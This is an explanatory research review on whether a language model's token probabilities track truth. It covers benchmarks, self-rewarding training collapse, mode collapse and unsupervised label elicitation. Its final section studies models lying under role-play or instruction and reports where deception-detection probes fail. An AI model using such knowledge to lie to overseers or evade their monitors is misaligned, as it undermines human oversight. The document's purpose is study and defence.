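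TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more based on the weaknesses they had found, without testing them first. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

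A multiple-choice version tests likelihood directly. For each question, Lin and colleagues calculated the likelihood of every true and false reference answer, then scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and here too the larger models did worse.

Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the set might only have captured odd phrasing that confused it. To check this, they changed one to three words per question to make ordinary trivia questions with the same form. Larger models did better on those. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores, and the GPT-Neo/J models, which they hadn't used for filtering, showed the same trend. So the falsehoods probably come from the content of the questions. However, the models all date from 2021 or earlier, and most weren't trained to be truthful.

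### Answers that the question makes more likely

If false answers are likely because they are common, it might help to divide out how common they are. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, took this idea from schemes that pay crowdworkers more for an answer that is commoner than expected. For a response r to a question q, the score is

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?"),

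where the denominator is the response's probability after a lone question mark. This is the same kind of ratio that Holtzman and colleagues used to correct for rare wordings (its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information). Goel's example asks which Dutch city is home to the government. Amsterdam may be the likelier answer, but the score can still pick The Hague if the question raises its probability by a larger factor.

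Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA by having base models choose among the reference answers:

| Model | Highest likelihood | Highest likelihood after dividing by length | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain over plain likelihood is 24 points, for LLaMA-2 7B, but length normalization alone accounts for 20 of them. The benchmark also favors any score that avoids common answers, because Lin and colleagues built it from questions whose common answers are false. Goel took a shortlist of likely answers, picked the one with the lowest probability after "?", and noticed that this appeared to work better as the shortlist grew, even though the choice then barely depends on the question. Other tests are therefore more informative. The score raised accuracy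 by 5 to 9 points on choosing the right ending for a story, and changed it by between −1 and +4 points on questions about causes and effects.

The method also lowers accuracy on some questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy fell from 86 to 29 percent on questions such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75 to 8 percent in a category called "misinformation". In many of the categories where plain likelihood did better, the correct answer is "I have no comment". That reply could follow almost any question, so no particular question raises its probability much. Goel suggests requiring a minimum probability or ratio and giving the noncommittal reply when no answer reaches it, but the threshold would need tuning.

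More seriously, the ratio doesn't penalize a myth tied to a particular question. "Seven years of bad luck" is rare in general but common after a question about broken mirrors, so its score should be very high. Results on superstitions were accordingly mixed, with accuracy rising from 41 to 77 percent for LLaMA-2 13B but falling from 64 to 59 percent for GPT-2 XL. The score corrects for answers that are common whatever the question, such as the name of a country's largest city, but it won't necessarily correct for false beliefs.

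### Dice, coins and marbles

The correct probability of each outcome of a fair die roll is known, so researchers can compare it with the probability a model assigns. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts for tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a card, and asked for only the result. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of almost 1. It gave a roll of 4 a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. DeepSeek-Chat gave the seven of hearts a probability of 0.994 when the prompt asked for a random card. When asked about the odds, both models stated them correctly.

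Every answer in the test was valid, such as 4 for a die or heads for a coin, but GPT-4.1's average probability for its own answers ranged from almost 1 for the coin to about 0.03 for a random date. Token probability mostly reflected how many outcomes were possible and how strongly the model favored one of them, and it carried no information about whether an answer was acceptable. The test used only five samples per prompt, but the gaps for coins and dice are too large to be due to chance.

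Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on prompts that contain the numbers needed to work out the odds. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent, when the correct probability is just over 50 percent. Across about 200,000 marble questions and similar word problems, a rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous option came closer to the true probabilities than any of the twelve instruction-tuned models. Some models hardly used the numbers. GPT-4o-mini often favored whichever color came first, and Llama 3.1 8B often favored the one that came second.

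Instruction tuning made the probabilities much more concentrated. On the marble questions, the tuned models' probabilities had about half the entropy of the correct ones. Lovering and colleagues couldn't judge the base models well, because these models put much of their probability on words other than the two colors.

Newer models still sample poorly from known distributions. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for 100 independent answers to each of 448 problems with a known distribution, then used a lenient statistical test to check whether the answers could have come from it. GPT-5.4 passed on 15 percent of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5 percent. Reasoning helped somewhat, but no model passed on more than 40 percent. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found that 10 of 11 frontier models failed on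 all 15 distributions when each number came from a separate request. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median pass rate was 7 percent, perhaps because the earlier numbers were then in its context.

As Wagner and Abend argue, always answering "heads" is a fault only if the user wants a random draw. Still, the experiments show that an overseer who reads a token probability of 0.997 as the chance that the marble is red will be badly wrong, even if the model can state the correct odds.

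### Testing reasoning against priors

A model may get an unusual question wrong because it lacks a fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test called TrapQA to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled out only one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model being tested had to pick the right scientist from the two names without searching the web. They also asked it two separate questions to check whether it knew the deciding fact about each candidate.

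| Model and setting | Wrong on all 2,925 questions | Wrong when it answered both fact questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% |
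| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% |

More than half of the errors in most settings occurred even though the model had answered both fact questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors at all. Reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and the other two little or not at all. (Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.)

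TrapQA also has 500 everyday choices in which a common association suggests the wrong answer. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between two associations. The odds of the wrong answer are roughly the training frequency of the misleading association divided by that of the right one, adjusted for how strongly each leads to its answer. If the misleading association is 50 times as frequent and the prompt's evidence favors the right one by only 20 to 1, the odds favor the wrong answer by 2.5 to 1. The basic version of their theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the candidates at all. That assumption is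 too strong, because most models usually got the answer right. An extension allows a limited shift, as in this example.

In every setting, models failed less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent otherwise. Under the simplest form of this explanation, in which models just prefer the more common name, they should have failed more often in those cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that associations between a person and a particular award or institution are responsible, but without access to the training data, they couldn't measure how frequent those associations were.

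These errors are also hard to catch without outside evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.53, and two other uncertainty-based methods did little better, at 0.55 and 0.58. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. Hu and colleagues didn't test plain sequence likelihood, but they describe the errors as often confident, so it would detect them poorly too.

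### From constructed cases to ordinary use

The cipher and riddle experiments support the claim that making the right answer less ordinary, or a wrong answer more familiar, causes more errors when the task is held fixed. Most of these experiments recorded only the model's answers, so they are indirect evidence that it gave the wrong answer a high probability. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and the marble questions measured the probabilities directly and found the same kind of failure.

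None of these error rates applies to ordinary use, because researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. Suppose 1 percent of users' questions invite a popular falsehood, and a model gets 42 percent of those wrong but only 3 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 3.4 percent. Likelihood could rank answers well overall and still fail on the questions that invite a falsehood. Lin and colleagues warn that their benchmark may over- or underestimate the truthfulness of a deployed system, and Hu and colleagues say that TrapQA doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice. To estimate that, an overseer would have to check the model's answers to a random sample of users' questions.

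## What happens when models are trained to raise their own probability

A score can rank a model's answers well and still be a poor training target, because training changes which answers the model gives. Bad answers with high scores may be too rare to affect the correlation between score and quality, but training on the score makes them common.

Suppose a model's solutions to mathematics problems fall into three groups with the invented mean log-probabilities below. Only one output in a thousand is a repetitive loop. Developers usually train for a high reward r while penalizing distance from the starting model π₀. The best possible result is then

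π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model's mean log-probability is the reward, the outputs change as follows:

| Output | Reward | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | −0.30 | 60% | 79% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Wrong solution | −0.40 | 39.9% | 19% | 6% | almost 0% |
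| Loop | −0.02 | 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 99.95% |

Before training, the score separates right from wrong outputs with an AUROC of 0.9975. Mild optimization improves accuracy, but strong optimization produces almost only loops. The reward in this example stays fixed, whereas a model rewarded for its own current probabilities can also increase its reward by becoming more certain of whatever it already writes.

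### Rewards without an answer key

Reference answers for reinforcement learning are expensive to produce. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards that need no references because they come from the model's own outputs. For an answer y with n tokens, the main ones are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | Π P(yₜ \| x, earlier tokens) |
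| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σ log P(yₜ \| x, earlier tokens) |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/n) Σ Hₜ |
| Self-Certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ Pₜ) |
| Shared meaning | Share of sampled answers that mean the same as y |
| Majority vote | 1 if y gives the most common final answer among the samples, otherwise 0 |

Pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, Hₜ is its entropy, and U is the uniform distribution. The first four rewards use token probabilities. The last two use agreement between samples, so they reward the probability of an answer rather than the probability of one wording of it.

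### From a majority to near-certainty

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the distribution the model started with. The mathematics is simplest for the majority vote. If a share p of the model's solutions gives the most common answer, the formula for π* turns that share into

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting share of 0.40, the run goes as follows:

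| Round | Majority answer | Another answer that started at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so accuracy rises from 40 to 93 percent in three rounds if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30 to 3 percent if the other answer is right.

He and colleagues prove that the majority's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress. In practice, each round is a single training step, which moves the share only part of the way. When they trained a model on one problem with 1,024 samples per step, the majority's share rose from 13 percent at the first step to 39 percent at the tenth, 91 percent at the twentieth and 99.8 percent at the fiftieth.

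The proof also assumes that the penalty in each round measures distance from the latest model. If it always measured distance from the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. The experiments used no penalty by default.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of contest problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true labels. Later, accuracy on the contest problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, so someone monitoring only the reward would have thought training was going well.

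They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. A penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This is unsurprising because, by the formula above, a penalty that weak would still let one full round multiply the majority's odds by e²⁰⁰.

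The rewards failed in different ways, consistent with the length biases of sums and averages. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities made answers very short. Rewarding mean log-probability or low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability would reduce the bias toward short answers. But mean log-probability was one of the two rewards that produced repetition, so this change would probably replace very short answers with repetitive ones.

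Majority voting and Self-Certainty degraded most slowly. He et al. describe eventual collapse as inevitable, but some of their runs didn't collapse. Self-Certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of samples, but it brought little improvement. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the majority-vote reward agreed with the true reward for more than 80 percent of the samples throughout training. Larger models weren't necessarily more stable, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

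To see whether training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it turned two wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one.

He and colleagues propose using the time a base model takes to collapse to decide whether to train it with true labels. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained on majority votes also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens. They say the test requires no labels, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, and calculating reward accuracy requires the right answers. An overseer without those answers would need another way to detect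 collapse.

### Why small sets of problems are safer

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained for 600 steps on random subsets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to the familiar collapse with 512 or more.

This makes the method useful for test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the unlabeled questions it is about to answer. Training on 40 contest problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate contest, without collapse. In another test, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, its single answers averaged 68.1 percent accuracy, while majority voting over 1,024 samples from the original model reached 50.8 percent.

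If training only strengthened each problem's initial majority, single answers could hardly have become more accurate than the original majority vote, so some of the improvement must have carried over between problems. He and colleagues observed this when they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-reward solutions were mostly wrong. In each case, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. But the model had also gone from wrong to right on those two in the earlier single-problem runs, so they may be unusually easy to fix.

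Early gains may not come from information in the reward. He et al. mention an earlier explanation, that models first learn the expected answer format. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) cites earlier work in which even random rewards improved some base models.

Ding also offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the model's log-odds for + on problem i are

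zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v pushes the model toward the same answer on every problem, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number or a habit of giving short answers. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v gets some from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening on each one and gives a small shared bias more time to grow. If the bias grows large enough, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

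With three samples per problem, the average push toward the majority is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the preferred answer. F is largest at p ≈ 0.79, where it equals 0.096. A shared bias grows only while the model is less certain than that. Collapse should begin at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[0.096/F]),

where δ is the initial size of the shared bias and F is the push at the start of training. With invented values of δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 660 problems if the model starts at p = 0.6, and about 3,400 if it starts at 0.7. Above 0.79, the shared bias shrinks whatever the number of problems.

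Simulations of this model confirmed the predictions. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs, based on the network's initial state, were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding's evidence supports the mechanism, but it doesn't give a safe dataset size for a large language model.

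Wrong majority labels appear to drive the collapse in language models. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and found that ignoring problems where the majority vote was wrong kept performance stable. This fits Ding's account, because if a model drifts toward giving the same answer to every problem, most of the votes for that answer are wrong. But developers can only ignore the wrong votes if they know which ones they are.

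Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate whether each majority vote was right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. A second classifier selected which doubtful problems to label. With true labels for 20 percent of the samples, the method beat majority-vote training and came much closer to the performance of full supervision. Labeling randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse.

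Another option is to base the reward on a check of the answer instead of the model's confidence in it. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own expressions were valid, and those judgments served as the reward. This gave higher accuracy than rewarding mean log-probability. The judgments became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered. For the base model, success depended on the wording of the checking prompt.

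### Typicality bias in human preferences

Developers can also reward typical text without meaning to when they train a chatbot on human preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people systematically prefer familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" causes much of mode collapse, the tendency of post-trained models to give nearly the same response every time. The paper reports that raters tended to prefer the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the two responses were equally correct.

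The formula for π* shows what follows. Suppose raters' scores equal a response's true quality q(y) plus α log π₀(y | x), where α measures the bias. If the reward captures these scores perfectly, then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

Among equally good responses, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, as power sampling does. Suppose five equally good openings for a story have base probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3 and the most likely opening's probability rises to 78 percent. With β = 0.02, it rises to 97 percent. More accurate reward models wouldn't help, because the bias is in the scores they learn from.

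The same bias can favor a myth over a true answer. If the base model gives the myth ten times the probability of the truth, the trained model prefers the truth only if the truth's quality score exceeds the myth's by more than (α + β) × ln 10. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the required margin is 0.35, compared with 0.12 without the bias.

Evidence from 2026 confirms that post-training concentrates probability, but suggests that human preferences are not the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares models' answers with the distributions requested in the prompts, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. For OLMo-2, this distance was 0.24 in the base model and rose to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement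 learning with checkable answers.

Nearly half of the increase came before preference training, and more came after it. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model reportedly post-trained only on example responses, but it didn't rise when a Qwen base model was trained further on code. Typicality bias may therefore contribute to mode collapse, but it can't be the only cause.

Fine-tuning can also reverse mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two answers from a model match, divided by how often two human answers match. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real survey responses, all four were close to 1. On programming tasks, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more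 varied than people. Fine-tuning moved both the high and low ratios toward 1.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the model's and the people's matching rates can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, allows a difference of at most 0.1. This is an argument against the view that language models inherently collapse. It is compatible with the account of typicality bias, because these models learned from examples of the desired distribution rather than from biased preferences. They also accept that no amount of preference data removes a bias in the preferences.

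Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for several responses with their probabilities, which prompts the model to describe a distribution instead of giving its most likely answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asking GPT-4o for a distribution this way reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.03 on five simple tasks. The stated probabilities may not be what helps, though, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that simply asking for all the answers works about as well or better.

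### Correcting for trivial text

Stories and essays have no reference answers to grade against, so a reward based on the model's own confidence would be especially convenient for them. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a reward favors trivial text. If the reward for each token is its log-probability under a fixed model, the model being trained maximizes its reward by imitating greedy decoding, which makes its text predictable and formulaic.

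Their correction compares a model before and after fine-tuning on good writing. If a token's probability is b before and s after, its reward is

r = log s + k × (1 − s)^λ × log(s/b).

The ratio s/b is high for tokens that are typical of good writing in particular, and the factor (1 − s)^λ removes the bonus from tokens that are already nearly certain. Suppose a stock phrase continues with probability 0.9 under both models, while a more distinctive word has b = 0.05 and s = 0.2. The values of log s are −0.11 for the stock phrase and −1.61 for the distinctive word, so a plain confidence reward gives the stock phrase the higher score. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the distinctive word scores +0.61 and the stock phrase stays at −0.11.

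These are scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Long-form writing | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good writing | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| Then plain confidence reward | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| Then corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 |

The plain reward also improved most scores, so some confidence training can help even with writing. The correction helped more and reduced the loss of entropy. But the graders were language models, which may share a bias toward conventional text. The method also needs supervision, since it uses a collection of good writing for fine-tuning and compares the model's outputs with reference texts during reinforcement learning.

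### Searching for the most predictable labels

A developer can also use a model's probabilities to create training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels that a base model finds most predictable as a whole. For claims x₁ to x_N with labels such as "true" and "false", they calculate

M = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims).

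The score is high if the other labels make each label easy to guess, which should happen when all of them follow one concept that the model knows. But nothing in the formula requires that concept to be truth. Here are three ways to label 100 political claims, with invented probabilities:

| Labeling rule | Typical probability of each label | M |
|---|---|---|
| Factually true or false | 0.90 | −10.5 |
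| Liberal or conservative | 0.95 | −5.1 |
| The same label for every claim | 0.99 | −1.0 |

To exclude the last solution, Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for logical contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and also B better than A. The search usually starts with eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

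They then trained Llama base models on the labels and measured accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Reference or human labels | Labels from the search | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

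People got only 60 percent on the blog posts, so the search recovered an ability that human labelers couldn't have taught. The TruthfulQA result is also striking because plain likelihood did so badly on these questions in older models. One possible reason is that after a list of accurately labeled claims, another accurate label is the likely continuation. Llama may also have seen these public questions in training, which Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out.

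Contamination is less of a concern in their largest test. They used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

The method fails if nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but nothing in the task indicated this rule. The search did no better than chance.

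A more worrying failure occurs when the prompt names the right property but the method labels the data by a different one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. They asked for factual accuracy, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

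Canavan and colleagues replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a procedure that needs less compute. It repeatedly relabels examples with the model's own earlier labels in the prompt, and earlier work had found it similarly accurate. It found political leaning in the first test but was the exception in the comment test. The other methods were mostly probes on internal activations. The results therefore show that labels based on a model's probabilities can fail in this way, but not how often the full search would fail.

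Smaller distractions also caused errors. When a math prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On a mixture of math solutions and political value judgments, the methods were about as confident on the value judgments, which have no right answer, as on the math.

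Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against. Labels from an easier task sometimes helped. A probe trained only to identify the larger of two numbers separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

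## Whether likelihood can reveal that a model is lying

Neither a high nor a low likelihood shows whether a model is lying, because a model can represent the truth and still give a falsehood a higher probability. If a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" becomes likely because it follows the instruction, and the honest answer, "Canberra", becomes unlikely. Training can have the same effect without any instruction, since every example or reward that favors a false answer raises that answer's probability.

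Under a common definition, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) adopt in *Did you lie?*, a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. Here are three measurements that an overseer could try, with invented values for a model that has just answered "Sydney" because the prompt asked for a wrong answer:

| Measurement | How an overseer gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the statement | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | 0.90 |
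| Probability of "yes" | Ask the model whether Sydney is the capital and read the probability of "yes" | 0.04 |
| Probe score for "true" | Run a trained classifier on the model's activations at the answer | 0.10 |

If a follow-up question asks the model whether its statement is true, the probability of "yes" is also a token probability, but it applies to a judgment about the statement. It reveals a lie only if the model answers that question honestly. A probe doesn't depend on an honest answer, but it needs access to the model's activations and usually labeled examples. If the true examples were also more likely as text, the probe may have learned to measure likelihood.

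An overseer who knows that a model was instructed to lie can remove the instruction and recompute the likelihood of the model's answer. The false answer "Sydney" should then be unlikely. This check doesn't work when the model learned the lie in training, because there is no instruction to remove.

### Truth directions and merely likely text

Researchers considered early on whether they might be confusing truth with likelihood. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They also built a dataset of text that states no facts, in which the last token is either the most likely or the 100th most likely continuation under Meta's LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on this text learns only likelihood, so its performance on factual statements shows how much of the results likelihood alone could explain.

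They also used negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'isla' does not mean 'island'". The correlation between truth and log-probability under LLaMA-2-70B was −0.89 for negated translations and −0.63 for negated statements about cities. False statements were usually likelier, probably because "island" is a natural word after "isla" whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that measured likelihood would get most of these statements wrong.

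In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the scores of published probes with those of classifiers that saw only the letters and words of each statement. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96 to 99 percent accurate on negated translations, while the text classifier was at chance. This is strong evidence that the probes found more than wording or likelihood, at least for short, simple statements. On two datasets that compare numbers, however, the text classifier was 97 to 99 percent accurate, so a high probe score there shows little about the model.

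In these tests, the models only read statements researchers had written. (Ravfogel and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on toy texts can also learn to separate true from false.) But a lie detector has to work on falsehoods a model produces itself, often in a context that makes them likely.

### Lies that are likelier than the truth

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) collected such falsehoods by giving models roles that clash with the facts. The 15 roles include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in the role and once as a normal assistant, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer as a normal assistant. This definition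 is broader than the usual one, since a role-playing model may not be trying to mislead anyone.

Honest responses had a higher likelihood than the paired lies in 83 percent of cases, with an average log-likelihood of −1.68, compared with −3.35 for the lies. A probe that had learned only likelihood would therefore look like a fairly good lie detector on this dataset. A probe could also separate lies from honest responses by detecting the type of prompt, because every lie follows a role-play prompt and every honest response follows the normal one.

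To remove both advantages, von Klinski and colleagues placed the honest and the false response after the same role-play prompt. The false response is then the one the model would normally write. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with one other property:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt describes a quiz in which only false answers score points, and most of the earlier answers in it are false. For all 100 questions, the model gave the false answer a higher likelihood than the true one, with average log-likelihoods of −0.001 and −4.38.
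- **Persona's belief:** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the model free to answer either way.
- **Compliance:** The prompt requires a format such as square brackets. The wrong answer follows the format and the right answer doesn't.

They trained eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with each probe described by its training data. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false answers above true ones.

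| Training data | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, unsupervised | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, supervised | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
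| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
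| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many existing probes strongly track properties such as compliance or likelihood, but their results support this much better for compliance. Across the three models, the earlier probes scored below chance in 19 of 27 compliance results but in only 6 of 27 likelihood results. On Llama, three of these probes separated true from false answers almost perfectly even though every false answer was more likely. Scores such as 0.64 may mean that likelihood partly misled a probe, or only that the probe works poorly on one-word answers.

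The likelihood test may also be too easy. Each quiz question comes with a line giving its "factual assessment", so a probe could score well by checking whether the answer agrees with a word already in the prompt.

To train the new probe, the researchers used the true and false statements in chat form, plus questions under an instruction such as "always answer with No". They labeled each answer by whether it was factually correct. Whenever the instruction called for the wrong answer, the models gave that answer more than 99 percent of the probability shared between the two options. The training data therefore separates truth from both likelihood and compliance, so perfect scores on those tests are no surprise, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The role-play results are more impressive because the training data contained no such roles. The new probe averaged 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on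 Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 when both responses followed the same role-play prompt. Its lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books on Gemma 3.

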